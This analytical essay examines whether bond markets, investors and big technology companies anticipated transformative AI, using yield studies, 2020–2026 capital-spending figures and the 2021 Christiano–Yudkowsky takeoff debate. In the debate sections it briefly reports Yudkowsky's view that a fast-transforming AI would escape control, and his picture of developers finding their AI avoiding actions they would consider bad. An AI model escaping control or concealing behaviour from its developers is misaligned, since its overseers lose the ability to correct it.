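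Investors seem to look some years ahead when they price shares. In February 2026, an essay describing mass white-collar unemployment by 2028 spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin took this as a sign of how forward-looking financial markets are, though the host said the essay had only "allegedly" caused the fall.

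### How yields moved around model releases

If a new AI model changes what investors expect, bond yields might move when it comes out. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that good news about AI should raise yields. Yields instead fell after these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

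To test whether a fall of that size could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and checked how often yields moved as much around those. The fall was statistically significant when measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, even allowing for the number of bonds they had tested, but not when measured over 30 days on either side.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were small enough to be chance. This pattern held when they left out any single release, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

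Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered 2023 and 2024, and the effects it found would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25 percent. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

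It is also unclear why good news about AI would lower yields. In the standard theory, yields fall when investors expect slower growth, or think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, each release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a surprisingly large drop of about 1.5 points in growth or 2.9 points in the chance of an extreme outcome.

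Other explanations are compatible with investors expecting faster growth. Wealth may shift away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's later model. Rich people who profit from AI may save most of their gains, partly in bonds. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. If that were the main cause, the price of insurance against an American default should have moved too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

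The study makes it less likely that bond traders ignore AI altogether. It is poor evidence that they expect AGI, because several of these explanations require only an AI boom that makes some people rich. Nvidia's share price also showed no clear change around the same releases, though several of the leading laboratories use its chips.

### Real yields at the end of 2026

Long-term real rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. On 23 November 2026 the ten-year rate was 2.78 percent and the 30-year rate was 3.19 percent, roughly double its level at the end of 2022 (aktiencheck, *US-Anleihen*, 2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that an auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November produced the highest real yield since July 2002. By early December the ten-year rate had reached 2.95 percent (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*,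 2026). The record is 4.41 percent, from January 2000.

Much of this has nothing to do with AGI. American inflation was 3.8 percent in October 2026, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate in December. Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) quotes analysts who blame both heavy government borrowing and AI investment. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with the government for savers' money, which raises rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy.

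The bank ING has tried to separate these forces. It estimates that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. ING attributes roughly 70 percent of AI's share to hopes of higher productivity and growth, and about 25 percent to company borrowing.

The economist Robin Brooks thinks even this overstates AI's effect on yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he argues that American data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause of higher yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he treats the sharp fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen too, but they barely moved.

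Yields did fall on two other occasions as investors grew worried about AI. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes one in mid-October, and Bloomberg's *Treasuries eye longest rally in five months on haven demand* describes another on 20 November. But investors often buy government bonds for safety when shares fall, so these episodes are weak evidence about investors' long-term growth expectations.

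If AI caused a fifth of the 1.6-point rise in the 30-year real rate since 2022, it added about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the 0.5 points the 2023 model adds for a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. If AI caused the entire rise, the corresponding chance would be between 20 and 45 percent. The model is too crude for either figure to count as a forecast, but even the entire rise is far below the 13 points the model adds for an even chance of transformative AI within five years. Halperin reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75 percent. He told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco.

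### Why money can reach AI companies anyway

AI companies can raise large sums while bond investors expect no transformation, because people may invest in AI with much less confidence in AGI than it would take to move bond rates noticeably. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of building AGI and becoming worth thirty times what she pays, and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average she expects to triple her money, so the investment may be attractive even though she thinks AGI is unlikely. If every saver in the world agreed with her about the 10 percent chance, the 30-year interest rate might rise by half a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of inflation, deficits and central bank policy.

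Funding AI development also takes fewer people than moving interest rates does. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars because they believed something like another Industrial Revolution was close. Such sums can pay for a great deal of AI development, but they are small compared with the savings that determine interest rates.

Low bond yields suggest that savers in general had not seen AGI coming by the end of 2026, at least as something that would soon make everyone rich or kill everyone. This is evidence against Christiano's prediction if "people" means savers in general, but not if it means the laboratories and the investors who back them. Enthusiasm for AI shares is consistent with his view, but investors would be about as enthusiastic if they only expected AI to be a very good business.

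Wider recognition that AGI is coming might even make AI harder to finance. If most savers expected explosive growth, they would want to spend more now and lend less, so the laboratories would have to pay higher interest rates to borrow for data centres. The laboratories would keep building only if they expected profits large enough to cover the higher interest.

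## Why recognition might or might not turn into enough money

The laboratories and their backers can fund AI development without money from most savers, but only if they act early on what they know. Much of Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) disagreement about takeoff was over whether people with money behave this way. Christiano expected them to spend heavily on whatever would clearly be profitable. Yudkowsky thought the world was not run well enough for that.

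Yudkowsky explained this with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who calls something a secret if people could know it but few do. The line of research that leads to AGI might be such a secret. According to Yudkowsky, *Takeoff speeds* assumes there will be no secrets like this, so many powerful people will know the path to AGI and how profitable it is, and several companies will fund every promising line of research as soon as it opens up. Yudkowsky has written fiction set in such a world. If Covid appeared there, vaccine factories would already be ready, because somebody would have worked out that fast vaccines are profitable in a pandemic. Yudkowsky told Christiano that readers of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about why societies fail to do obviously useful things, would recognise the assumption.

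### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

Yudkowsky distinguishes efficient prices from inexploitable markets, which people often confuse. A price is efficient, relative to what you know, if you can't predict which way it will move on average. A market is inexploitable if you can't profit from what you know, even when the price is wrong. For example, an outsider who sees that house prices in a town are too high can only decline to buy. She can't bet against a particular house, so her knowledge does little to lower its price.

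A society is adequate at something if it has already taken the obvious, cheap opportunities to do it. Adequacy is always relative to a particular goal and cost, so the same society can be adequate at one thing and very inadequate at another. For example, a society is adequate at saving lives for $10 each if it already uses every well-known way of saving them at that price.

He gives three main reasons why worthwhile things go undone. First, the people who decide may not be the people who benefit, as when a scientist whose career depends on citations skips a trial that would help patients but earn few citations. Second, people who know something may be unable to convince those who decide, because people with bad ideas sound just as sincere. Third, everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave unless others do too. For example, a startup needs several rounds of funding, so its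 first investors will avoid a founder whom they expect later investors to avoid, even if every investor privately thinks the prejudice against that founder is silly.

Any of three problems could keep money away from AGI. A manager who invests her company's money in AGI may lose her job if she is wrong, but will receive only a small part of the gain if she is right. Investors may be unable to tell a researcher who knows how to build AGI from the many who don't. And if a laboratory will need ever larger sums, its first backers must also believe that others will invest later.

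But Yudkowsky's account also gives a reason to expect enough investment. He thinks that when many capable people compete hard for something, usually money or status, few easy ways to get more of it remain, and that societies mostly fail where the people who could do the work wouldn't get the reward. An AGI that a company can own and sell looks more like an opportunity to make money than like a neglected medical trial. So we can't tell whether societies will underinvest in AGI just from the fact that they are often inadequate. It also depends on whether early investors would profit.

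### Half the money six months earlier

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people would invest enough to make progress smooth. If a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, he thinks it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier and train a system that could "merely radically transform the world", because that system would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

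Suppose X is $10 billion. Six months earlier, a rival could have trained the weaker system for $5 billion. If that system earns $3 billion a month, the rival takes in $18 billion before the better system arrives. Even if it then loses every customer immediately, it is $13 billion ahead. It would break even with revenue of about $830 million a month.

The same reasoning applies to the $5 billion system, since somebody could have trained a weaker one for $2.5 billion six months earlier. Each six-month step back halves the cost, so the cost of the largest training run rises fourfold a year. If the final run costs $1 trillion, the largest run would have cost $250 billion one year earlier, about $63 billion two years earlier and about $1 billion five years earlier. The reasoning stops applying at the point where a system is too weak to earn back its cost.

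This doesn't quite amount to heavy investment long in advance, because the final run in the chain costs more than all the earlier ones put together. The argument rules out a large gap between one project and the next. Yudkowsky thinks such a gap is possible, and that somebody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the right path to AGI before anybody else has spent $100 million on it.

The argument makes several assumptions, and Yudkowsky disputes most of them. One is that a system built with half the money would be worth a good part of what the full system is worth. His counterexample is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. If AI's ability to improve itself has a similar threshold, the $5 billion system might earn only $100 million a month and lose its backers $4.4 billion.

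He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company slightly worse than Amazon has to compete with Amazon, whereas the weaker AI in Christiano's argument has no better rival for six months.

Investors must also know beforehand that the system will work. If they give it a 10 percent chance, they will invest $5 billion only if they expect a success to bring at least $50 billion in profits. The argument therefore still depends on recognition, because people who doubt that AGI is possible will turn down an investment that would have made them rich.

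The company must then be allowed to sell what it has built and must earn enough from it. Yudkowsky pointed out that competing sellers of an AI coding tool might earn much less than the tool is worth to its users. The company must also be able to control the system. He thinks any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite resistance from human institutions, would be powerful enough to escape control, so sensible developers would hold it back.

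Training also gets cheaper over time, which gives companies a reason to wait. Suppose the cost of training the $5 billion system halves in six months. A company that waits saves $2.5 billion but gives up $18 billion in profits, so waiting loses money. But if the system would earn only $300 million a month, the company gives up just $1.8 billion, and waiting is the better choice. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for systems that are already very profitable, and weaker for the crude early versions at the start of the chain.

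Christiano makes the same argument about military power. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, someone could have spent less earlier to get a fairly large advantage, then used it to seize the AGI project. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was picturing a world where everyone can easily control the most powerful AI they can build and nobody has a technical lead like DeepMind's in 2021.

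He allowed that a company might make money from an earlier system, such as a superhuman translator sold for six months before somebody built the decisive system. He didn't think this would stop the decisive system from killing everyone.

### Covid, regulation and boardrooms

Christiano had written that very powerful AI would emerge when crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably "freaking out". Yudkowsky answered that the world was, in a sense, freaking out about Covid, yet the FDA, the American drug regulator, still moved at a leisurely pace, and nobody scrambled to build more factories once the rich countries had most of their vaccines. He thought Christiano was imagining that other people would react to AI the way Christiano would.

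Covid shows that governments can recognise an emergency and still leave cheap, useful things undone. It is weaker evidence about companies. Many of the people still waiting for vaccines lived in countries that could pay little, so investors had less to gain from more factories than the world did. Yudkowsky's fictional world has no price ceilings on vaccines, which suggests that he too thinks investors' limited reward was part of the problem.

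His example from finance is closer to AI. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion on 20 September 2021, share prices were falling over troubles at the Chinese property company Evergrande. Yudkowsky had been reading about Evergrande for several weeks and asked why the markets had not reacted sooner. He thought they had also reacted late to Covid and bad mortgages. Far more people can trade shares than can build a chip factory or an AI laboratory, so if even share prices move late, he saw no reason to expect early investment in AI.

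Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5 percent, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, and Yudkowsky granted that a move of about that size was close to noise. The argument also proceeds in steps of six months, so a delay of a few weeks would hardly affect it, though a delay of a year or two would affect it a great deal.

Yudkowsky expected little investment mainly because of regulation. He thought it held back much of the economy in ways that better technology wouldn't fix. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but then wait years for permission to sell it. Countries could greatly increase output by letting more people immigrate and build houses, but they choose not to, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to hiring people abroad. A self-driving car that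 can handle 99 percent of situations could be very valuable in a new city built for such cars, but nobody is allowed to build one.

He concluded that the economy rewards only ideas clever enough to get around the rules. His example was Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to become worth a trillion dollars and attract huge amounts of electricity and computing power. An earlier digital currency, e-gold, had become illegal, and a slightly better version would have been too. If the same is true of AI, weaker systems will earn little, and investors will have little reason to pay for stronger ones.

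Yudkowsky also described how a system might produce an exciting result that leads a company's board to put $100 million into enlarging it. In this scenario, a slightly worse system existed earlier, as Christiano says it must, but it excited no one, so nobody raised half as much money for it.

Yudkowsky also asked how Nvidia, which Christiano believed was selling its AI chips at a tenfold markup, fitted a world in which competitors rush towards any large profit. Christiano replied that until recently Nvidia had not sold many chips, so taking its customers had not been worth much, and he expected competition to erode the markup. At least in the short run, though, he had overestimated how quickly rivals would pursue a profit that everyone could see. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder for those customers. He had also moved his own money from Nvidia into other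 chip companies, which had risen 50 percent over the previous year while Nvidia rose 70 percent.

### Where AI can earn money without permission

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on housing and medicine, which are heavily regulated. He expected rapid growth to begin with factories, robots, semiconductors, solar panels, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build these, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

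Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast of AI's arrival for the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in the second discussion. Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips, and no regulator had stopped it. She thought companies could make huge gains in areas the public never sees, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Yudkowsky doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was not sure. He conceded to Christiano and colleagues that AI would matter much more than he usually assumed if it could help with the whole process of making chips and there were no other bottleneck.

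Christiano also thought that investment could grow very large before most of the economy used AI. He told Yudkowsky that companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue by redirecting existing technology research. Google was already about 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 percent of it. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year went to AI research and about $100 billion to hardware research. He expected investment to reach trillions of dollars, mostly in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view.

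Christiano has been closer to the truth about regulation, at least as it affects investment. The leading AI companies' revenue grew quickly in 2025 without any loosening of the rules on building houses or selling drugs, and by late 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. Investors were willing to pay for more AI before it had transformed housing or medicine. Yudkowsky could reply that he had named AI coding tools as a lightly regulated business whose income might jump. His claim that regulation would keep AI from doubling world output is still untested.

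Christiano answered the boardroom story by saying that people usually build the first version of something somewhat before it would be a very big deal. This version is nearly useless but improves as they work on it. His example was Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, which he considered not yet useful in September 2021. He guessed that its income would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. A board that sees income double each year has a reason to invest more without waiting for one exciting result. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two.

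Both men made concessions that narrow the disagreement. Yudkowsky accepted that AGI might first come from an approach that had already made earlier investors rich and was now full of competitors. He objected to treating this as the default, because in most of the history he knew, somebody had to depart from the popular approach. If AGI comes from developing today's language models further, it will have come from the kind of lucrative, crowded approach he described.

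Christiano accepted that delay could be dangerous. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, would not or could not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Regulation or corporate caution could cause this by holding back money that later arrives all at once.

### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, quantifies the moment when people start to invest. Davidson believed that AI systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI software and hardware was only tens of billions. He therefore expected investment to grow faster once companies and investors "wake up" to what AI is worth. Companies might reinvest revenue from AI products, or impressive demonstrations might attract outside money, but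 he did not model either in detail. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the greater economic impact attracts more investment, and that investment improves AI further.

In the model, the wake-up happens at a single moment, when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson estimated that automating 20 percent of these tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so 6 percent would be worth about $3 trillion. He thought the AI of his time could automate less than 1 percent.

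Before the wake-up, the labour and equipment used in hardware research grow about 4 percent a year, and the labour used in software research grows about 20 percent. Afterwards these rates rise to 17 and 25 percent. The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on computing power doubles about every three years. Davidson based these guesses on the recent growth of the chip industry, the expansion of munitions production in wartime, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. He also capped hardware research at 1 percent of world output.

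A company can quickly use more of the chips that already exist, but extra spending on research takes longer to have an effect. In the model, hardware progress depends on the total of all past research spending, and one year adds little to that total. Davidson calculated that if annual spending on hardware research suddenly began to grow at 17 percent a year instead of 5, it would take about eight years for the total's growth rate to exceed 10 percent a year. He thought this forecast might be too slow, since research spending could more than double in one quick step, but he wasn't sure that the field could make good use of so much money at once.

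He also estimated that, at these rates of investment and without AI's help in the research, AI would take about eight years to go from being able to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. His median takeoff lasts three years, so most of its speed comes from AI's own contribution, although people must first invest enough to build that AI.

In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander reported Davidson's guess that the wake-up would happen around 2034 and said this already felt far too late. Alexander wondered whether it had already happened, though he didn't think the world was as obsessed with funding AI as a country at war is with making weapons. He suspected that people wake up gradually and that Davidson chose a single date to keep the model simple. The growth in spending since then suggests he was right that 2034 was too late and that people wake up gradually.

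Davidson's model isn't evidence that people will invest, because it assumes that they will. But it does show that heavy investment requires less foresight than Christiano's prediction suggests. Davidson's investors respond to what AI can already do, and start spending when it can do 6 percent of tasks, well before the 20 percent at which his takeoff begins. They may do so without thinking about AGI. This wouldn't happen in the case that worries Yudkowsky, where AI goes from doing little of value to being decisive, because investors would have nothing to respond to until it was too late.

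### How much investment would be best

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) calculates how much people should invest if AI develops as the model assumes, whereas Davidson guessed how much they would invest. The model links computing power and research to the share of tasks AI can do, and links that share to economic output. It then searches for the path of investment that gives people the most welfare over time. Spending on chips and research leaves people less to consume today but lets them consume more later, so investment is at its best level when another dollar spent on AI would add as much welfare later as it takes away now.

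In the model, the optimal investment in AI is far higher than what companies were spending in 2025. Davidson's round figures help explain why. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that pays for human labour. If AI that could do all this work were worth $50 trillion a year, getting it a month sooner would be worth about $4 trillion, far more than almost any sum companies have ever spent on research.

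Actual investors have good reasons to spend less. They don't know that AI will develop as the model assumes, and if they give it a 10 percent chance, the month is worth about $400 billion to them, not $4 trillion. A model like this also includes the benefits to everybody, and a company would count only those it can charge for. Companies can't easily borrow trillions of dollars against products that don't exist, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. Anyone who gave much weight to the chance that AGI kills everyone might want to spend much less, or at least go more slowly.

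The gap between the model and actual spending therefore doesn't measure how inadequate society is, because adequacy depends on what people know. If AGI really is coming and investors stay out because they think it's unlikely, they have failed to recognise it. They are inadequate in Yudkowsky's sense only if they know investing would be profitable and still don't invest.

### Profit and public goods

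Much of this disagreement is easier to judge if we separate activities that make money for whoever does them from public goods, which benefit everybody. Yudkowsky's strongest examples, such as vaccine factories for poorer countries, are largely public goods or things that governments forbid, so they are weak evidence that companies will pass up a large profit they are free to take.

Heavy spending on AI is equally weak evidence that people will spend enough on making it safe. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on safety research that would reduce the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The research would save the world $100 billion on average, far more than it costs. But if the company's owners would bear only a thousandth of the loss, it would save them $100 million on average, a tenth of what they would spend.

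Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want AI that follows their instructions and doesn't embarrass them. The least profitable safety work is on dangers that customers can't see, or that would appear only in later, more powerful systems. Christiano's argument about spending half the money six months earlier doesn't apply to this work, because doing it early brings no extra six months of profit.

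A company that slows down for safety may also lose its place to a rival. Yudkowsky described developers who notice that their AI has begun to avoid actions it knows they would consider bad. If they are wise, they stop and try to fix the problem. He expected them to fail, and he expected somebody else to go ahead if they held back. His book describes this kind of trap, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone.

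## How much has been spent on AI, and why

The spending figures show no sign that any leading company has held back for the sake of safety. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which at these companies now mostly means data centres and the chips inside them.

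Capital spending is only one measure of the money in AI. Others are investment in AI companies, the cost of research, and revenue from customers. Adding these up would count the same dollars several times. For example, if an investor puts $10 billion into a laboratory, the laboratory might pay Amazon $8 billion for computing power, and Amazon might spend $6 billion of that on Nvidia's chips. Those transactions would be recorded as $10 billion of investment, $14 billion of revenue and $6 billion of capital spending, but only $10 billion would have come into the industry.

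### Spending when Christiano made his prediction

Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This measure includes private funding of AI companies, mergers, acquisitions and minority stakes. Digital Applied (2026) puts the total at $581.7 billion, including $344.7 billion of private funding. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports a roughly 40-fold rise since 2013, which implies a 2013 total of about $15 billion and average growth of about 36 percent a year. These figures overstate how much new work investors paid for, because a company that buys an AI startup mostly pays the startup's previous owners.

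Capital spending was growing nearly as fast. Voronoi estimates that the four companies' total rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, or about 32 percent a year. Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in the middle of that period. Most of the money went to cloud computing, search, video and Amazon's warehouses. AI research was still cheap by comparison, and even in 2021 Christiano put the total spent on it at only about $10 billion a year.

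With so little money in the field, a small team could be almost the only one working on a problem. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Large companies were investing billions in improving other kinds of software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a big company's chips was trying to build a similar system.

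In 2018, the prediction of heavy investment in AI went well beyond what people were spending on it. The companies' total capital spending stayed fairly close to its old trend through 2025, although what they bought changed much more. If the total had kept growing at 32 percent a year after 2020, it would have reached about $370 billion in 2025 and $490 billion in 2026. The actual figure for 2025 was a little over $410 billion.

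### Capital spending since 2020

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run enormous data centres. The table's figures for the years to 2025 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The figures for 2026 are the companies' own plans, as Fitzgerald lists them.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
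| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (planned) | 720–740 | +73% to +78% |

Other counts differ by a few percent. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, for example, gives $251 billion for 2024. One reason is that only some counts include finance leases, under which a company takes equipment now and pays for it over several years.

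The four companies' spending plans for 2026 have grown during the year. In January they expected to spend about $640 billion in total. By late October Amazon was planning about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were delivering capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

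The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75 percent of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 would pay for AI infrastructure. Silicon Canals calculates that this comes to about $540 billion for the four companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle accounted for 13 percent of capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 2020 and 30 percent in 2025, and that analysts expect their share to reach 52 percent by 2028.

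The companies have also promised to spend much more. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These agreements spread the spending over several years.

Spending on training the largest models has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost has grown more slowly than computing power because chips have improved. If a dollar bought 40 percent more computation each year, the cost of the largest training runs would have risen about 3.6-fold a year. This is close to the fourfold annual rise implied by Christiano's argument about spending half the money six months earlier.

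### Before and after ChatGPT

About four fifths of the capital spending in the table, counting the plans for 2026, comes after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Only Microsoft, which already had a partnership with OpenAI, sped up straight away, and its capital spending rose 45 percent in 2023. Platformonomics finds that Meta and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, both cut capital spending in the first year after the launch. Google declared an internal "Code Red" but took more than a year to build noticeably faster.

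In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building of data centres, gave up leases on sites with gigawatts of power, and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time, so the pause may have had little to do with its expectations for AI.

The large companies invested late, given what people could have known. Papers on scaling laws had appeared by 2020, and laboratories were already increasing training compute about fivefold a year, but most of the large investments came only after ChatGPT had become a sensation. The time needed to plan and build data centres explains part of Google's delay, but a company that had anticipated ChatGPT would have started earlier. A one-year lag is also long compared with the six-month steps in Christiano's argument.

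The companies may still have been early relative to the arrival of AGI. If AGI comes in 2030, their spending took off six years before it. They behaved much like the investors in Davidson's model, who respond to what AI can already do. That makes 2023 and 2024 look like a wake-up that started at different times in different companies. Their spending is weaker evidence that people see AGI coming, since the companies only needed to see that ChatGPT was popular.

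### Christiano's forecasts in dollars

In 2021, Christiano forecast that investment would reach trillions, starting from rough figures of $10 billion a year for AI research and $100 billion for hardware research. Earlier the same evening, he had put spending on the relevant technologies at perhaps $1 billion a year. The investment he forecast included building new computer clusters as well as AI and hardware research, so capital spending counts towards it.

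On that reading, Christiano's forecast looks good so far, though it has not come true yet. The four companies are spending about $540 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and their total capital spending may pass $1 trillion in 2027, which would still be short of several trillion a year. Christiano also spoke of an industry that had invested trillions "in cumulative R&D". That standard is easier to meet because it adds up spending over many years, but harder because it counts only R&D. The four companies' all-time capital spending now exceeds $2 trillion, but much of that predates the AI boom and little of it was research.

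Research spending is harder to measure, because the same chips can train new models and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models. If a fifth of this year's spending on AI infrastructure went to research, that would be about $110 billion, roughly ten times Christiano's figure for 2021. The fifth is only a guess, but it suggests that research spending could have grown that much and still be far below $1 trillion.

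He also said that if things "get crazy", Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Google's capital budget for 2026 is about $200 billion, which would have sounded unbelievable in 2021. But that budget covers servers for search, YouTube, cloud customers and everything else, so his condition is not met.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that it is already hard to pull ahead when rivals are investing "mere hundreds of billions", and the industry's investment has clearly passed that level.

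Research spending has not jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, the leap that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. The four companies' capital spending was about $100 billion in 2020 and will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, so the same tenfold rise will have taken seven years, and it has not doubled in any single year. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, which is still far from a tenfold rise. Individual companies can move faster than the industry. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to more than triple its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

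His clearest mistake was to predict an "eventual move away" from Nvidia's type of chip, which would help to erode the company's markup. Five years later, Nvidia still leads the market for AI chips and makes very large profits from them.

Nvidia does have rivals. Google now sells systems built on its own chips, and Amazon designs chips called Trainium. Christiano said "eventual", so he could still turn out to be right. But Nvidia's profit has been visible for years, and well-funded competitors have not yet competed it away. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's doubts about how quickly companies chase an obvious profit, although making a chip as good as Nvidia's may be very hard.

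### Revenue as evidence about takeoff

In 2023 Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would bring in about $1 billion that year, and that revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in the following two or three years, if not faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI passed $10 billion during 2025, within his predicted window, and ended that year at $30.4 billion. By May 2026 Anthropic alone had announced annualized revenue of $30 billion. Revenue has grown much faster than the yearly doubling he had expected in 2021 for Codex.

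Christiano thought these numbers should already change people's minds about takeoff. Someone who believes in a fast takeoff expects AI to earn less before takeoff than Christiano does, but usually doesn't say how much less. Suppose she thinks takeoff is equally likely to start in each of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion in annual revenue. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, the first two steps are ruled out, and she had given only a two-thirds chance of revenue getting that high. Christiano expected it to, so his view becomes 1.5 times as likely relative to hers as it was before. The factor would be 3 at $100 billion, and is about 2.4 at the $30.4 billion of late 2025.

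One reader objected that Christiano was attributing views to people who didn't hold them. The reader argued that someone who expects a fast takeoff from a different kind of AI needs no opinion about how much language models will earn. The reader added that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so nobody sensible would have expected ordinary AI to stay below $1 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think AI's earnings will level off before AI transforms the world, and so must have some view about the level they will reach.

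The objection seems right about the early steps. Few people who believed in a fast takeoff would have bet against AI earning a billion dollars, so that revenue is only weak evidence against their view, and a factor of 2.4 probably favors Christiano's view too much. The objection gets weaker as revenue rises. Tens of billions of dollars are still compatible with AI being an ordinary, very successful product, but if AI were earning several trillion dollars a year, a believer in fast takeoff would have to explain why the systems earning it were not already transforming the economy.

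### Customers and rivals

Amazon attributes its spending almost entirely to demand. Quartz reported that when the company announced the $200 billion plan in early 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited strong demand for existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and said he expected a strong long-term return. In October he said AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years.

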